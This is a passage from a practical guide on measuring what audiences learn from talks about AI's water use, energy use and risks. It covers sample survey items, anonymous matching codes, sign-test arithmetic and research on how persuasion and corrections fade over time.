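3. About how much water does one short chatbot message use, including the water used to generate its electricity? *A spoonful or less / A cup / A half-litre bottle / A bucket / Not sure*
4. About what share of US electricity did data centers of all kinds use in 2024? *Under 1% / 1% to 10% / 11% to 30% / Over 30% / Not sure*
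5. Is there a serious risk that people will lose control of AI? *Yes / No.* Now imagine someone who gave the opposite answer. What reason might that person give? *(Write one or two sentences.)*
6. "A large data center can strain a town's water supply on the hottest days." *Definitely false / Probably false / Not sure / Probably true / Definitely true*

The correct answers are the third option for items 1 and 2, a spoonful or less for item 3, and 1% to 10% for item 4. Item 6 is a true statement included to detect overcorrection, in which people answer item 3 better but start to doubt item 6.

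Counting "Not sure" separately from wrong answers is useful because someone who goes from "a bottle" to "not sure" has made some progress. Multiple-choice scores overstate how much an audience has learned. In *Combatting rumors around the French election*, people who had read fact-checking articles got 67% of multiple-choice questions right, when guessing would have given 33%, but could recall only about 16% of the content unprompted.

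Item 5 adapts a method from Brand, Brady and Stafford (2025), *The Ideological Turing Test*. They asked 600 British people on opposite sides of Brexit, veganism and Covid-19 vaccines to write reasons for their own position and for the other one. People who held each position then rated how much they agreed with the reasons, without knowing who had written them. A reason written by an opponent passed if raters agreed with it at least as much as with the average genuine reason. Depending on the topic and side, 54% to 71% passed. Similarly, an organizer can shuffle the answers, hide whether each came from before or after the talk, and ask two people who hold the view whether they would give that reason themselves.

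Scores on this item may not rise much, since Brand and colleagues found no evidence that people who spent more time reading about a topic were better at imitating their opponents. The exercise can also change opinions. In *The Ideological Turing Test for moderation of issue-based affective animosity* (Gamba, Romero and Schoenebeck, 2025), 203 people argued for a position in writing or in an online debate. Those who argued for the side they opposed moved toward it, and some of that shift remained about two weeks later. They spent much longer on the task than someone writing two sentences would, but it is still sensible to put item 5 last on the form, after any question about concern.

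### Threats to a before-and-after survey

People who leave early are probably more bored or confused than those who stay, so a survey at the end overstates how well the talk went. The organizer can reduce this problem by collecting answers right after the talk, before the audience asks questions. Comparing the first answers of people who left with those of people who stayed also helps.

Some listeners will want to please the speaker. This matters less for factual questions than for questions about concern, because wanting to please doesn't help a listener know what share of electricity data centers use. Anonymous forms help, and so does having someone other than the speaker collect them.

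The first survey can also prompt people to listen for the answers or look them up on a phone. An easy check is to add a question that the talk doesn't cover. If scores on that question also rise, something other than the talk is raising them.

**Anonymous codes.** To see whose answers changed, the organizer has to match each person's before and after forms without knowing who filled them in. For a single evening, a card with the same number printed on both halves is easiest. Cards work less well over longer periods because people lose them. *Collecting quantitative experimental data from a non-WEIRD population* reports that 28 of 291 people in rural Sierra Leone had lost theirs after six months.

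For a later follow-up, people can build a code from facts that don't change. *Prosocial correlates of transformative experiences at secular multi-day mass gatherings* used letters from the name of the first road a person lived on, the day of the month they were born and letters from their mother's maiden name. *A brief interactive training with medical students improves their diabetes knowledge* used a favorite animal or ice cream flavor for a short session, but these might change within weeks.

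Codes fail to link some people's questionnaires. *Self-generated identification codes for anonymous collection of longitudinal questionnaire data* (1984) reports that codes linked 92% of school students' questionnaires after a month and 78% after a year. *Matching Anonymous Pre-Posttests Using Subject-Generated Information* checked 745 students' codes against a separate system of stickers and found that the codes matched 75% of pairs correctly, left 22% unmatched and matched 3% wrongly. Accepting codes that differ in one element raised the matching rate from 72% to 76% in *Design and application of Self-Generated Identification Codes (SGICs) for matching longitudinal data* (2016).

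People can learn from a survey they take before a talk, and the best way to keep this from distorting the results is to compare people who have heard the talk with similar people who haven't. At a single event, the organizer can hand out blue and yellow forms at random and ask people with blue forms to answer before the talk and people with yellow forms to answer after it, so that nobody sees the questions twice. People with yellow forms can leave before answering, so the organizer should count how many forms of each color come back.

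*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) shows why researchers prefer such comparisons. In its experiments, 3,208 Americans talked with an AI system that tried to change their political views, usually by arguing against them. Some had first read a warning that AI can be used to persuade. Orchinik and Rand point out that the change in people's views from before the conversation to after it isn't a clean measure of persuasion, probably because people who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time anyway. Comparing people who saw the warning with people who didn't avoids this problem, and it showed that the warning cut the change by about half. They also compared dropout between the groups and checked that the warning hadn't lowered trust in AI generally, which is the same kind of check as item 6.

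### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Sixty people answer the water question before and after a library talk, and their cards match.

| | Right after | Wrong after |
|---|---|---|
| **Right before** | 15 | 4 |
| **Wrong before** | 22 | 19 |

Before the talk 19 people were right (32%), and afterwards 37 were (62%). The net gain is the number who improved minus the number who got worse:

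(22 − 4) ÷ 60 = 30 percentage points

People who guess will sometimes change their answers by luck, so the organizer needs to know whether luck could explain the gain. The *sign test* ignores the 34 people who were right both times or wrong both times and looks only at the 26 who changed. If nothing but luck were at work, each of them would be as likely to get worse as to improve, like 26 tosses of a fair coin. There are 2²⁶, or about 67 million, possible sequences of 26 tosses, and 17,902 of them contain 22 or more heads. The test also counts equally lopsided results in the other direction, which doubles the probability:

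2 × 17,902 ÷ 67,108,864 ≈ 0.0005

Chance alone would produce a split this uneven about once in 1,900 talks. The size of the gain is much less certain. With 60 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 15 to 45 points.

The small probability makes luck a poor explanation, but it doesn't prove that the talk caused the improvement. The 22 people who improved may have looked up the answer, heard it from a neighbor or paid attention only because they had seen the question on the first survey, and the calculation would be the same in each case.

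It also excludes anyone who left early. Suppose 80 people filled in the first card and 20 of them left early. If none of those 20 learned or forgot the answer, the net gain across all 80 was 18 ÷ 80, or about 23 points. The organizer can report both figures.

### How long the effects last

Attitudes that shift in a conversation mostly shift back. Hackenburg and colleagues asked 2,782 of their participants to rate the same policies again five to ten months later (median ten). Right after the conversation, human persuaders, including professional canvassers and elite debaters, had moved people's ratings by 7.3 points on a 100-point scale. At follow-up, the effect was 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The AI systems' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9. In a separate experiment on charitable giving, the researchers detected no effect on a new donation about four and a half months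 later.

These were single conversations between strangers, with a median length of 14 minutes, and the effects of a talk followed by questions might last longer. But Battiston and colleagues also found that the effects of a political statement on policy views had disappeared after two months. A rise in concern measured as people leave a talk is therefore weak evidence of what they will think a year later.

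Knowledge may last better than attitudes, though no study here compared the two directly. In *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025) showed people false headlines, corrected them, and asked about them again after a week in one experiment and a month in another. Belief dropped immediately and then partly returned, but stayed below belief in uncorrected headlines.

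Without that last comparison, a follow-up can make a correction look weaker than it was. In *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?*, average belief in a corrected claim was about twice as high after a delay (3.82) as when measured immediately (1.92). But belief in claims that people had read without a correction was also higher after the delay (5.06, compared with 3.88). The benefit of the correction therefore shrank from 1.96 points to 1.24, so nearly two-thirds of it remained.

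Wahlheim and colleagues found that corrections showing both the false and the true details held up best after a month, although people also spent twice as long looking at them. Remembering the correction seemed to matter a great deal, since people who had recognized a correction at first but no longer did a month later believed the headline about as much as they had before the correction. It is therefore better to tell an audience "You may have heard it takes a bottle, but it takes a spoonful" than just "It takes a spoonful."

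There is less evidence on reminders sent later. Wahlheim and colleagues cite research in which repeated corrections about Covid-19 reduced false beliefs only temporarily. Emailing the main correction again two weeks after the talk takes little effort, so it is worth trying.

### With ten minutes

A volunteer can get a useful result from numbered cards and three questions, such as items 2, 3 and 6. With a small audience, matched cards work better than blue and yellow forms, because if 60 people are split into two halves of 30, chance alone could easily produce a 20-point difference.

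1. Before the event, choose the one question that matters most.
2. Take two minutes before the talk to have everyone answer, and collect the first half of each card.
3. Take two minutes straight after the talk to collect the second half.
4. Spend the other six minutes sorting the pairs into four piles for the chosen question: right both times, wrong both times, improved and got worse.

If ten people changed their answers, at least nine of them should have improved before the volunteer concludes that the change wasn't just luck (the two-sided probability is about 0.02). An eight-to-two split could easily be chance. The volunteer can count the other two questions at home, but should look at item 6 first in case the talk made people doubt something true.

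### With a budget

A funded program can run the same talk twice, a month apart, and randomly assign people to one of the two dates at registration. On the first date, the first group answers all six items after the talk, and the second group answers them online without having heard it. A month later, the first group answers again, and the second group answers just before its own talk. Both groups have then seen the questions the same number of times, so any difference in their scores a month later is unlikely to come from taking the survey. The program can match each person's answers using codes that participants make up themselves, and so see who forgot what they had learned.

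The program needs about 170 completed forms from each group at the follow-up to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15-point difference on one item. If a third of people drop out, it needs to register about 255 people for each date. The organizers should write down their main question before the first talk, because six items and two surveys create many chances for one result to look impressive by luck. They could also send the reminder email to a random half of the first group, but with about 85 people in each half, they could reliably detect only a large effect.

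A program that teaches AI more generally can add a ready-made test. Verí describes GLAT, a 20-item test of generative AI knowledge that predicted people's performance on tasks with AI better than their self-ratings did. AICOS-S, a 12-item test, has comparison scores from 2,131 German-speaking adults, with a median of 8. Neither test was designed to cover energy use or catastrophic risk, so the program would still need its own questions on those. If money runs short, it should drop the ready-made test before the comparison group.
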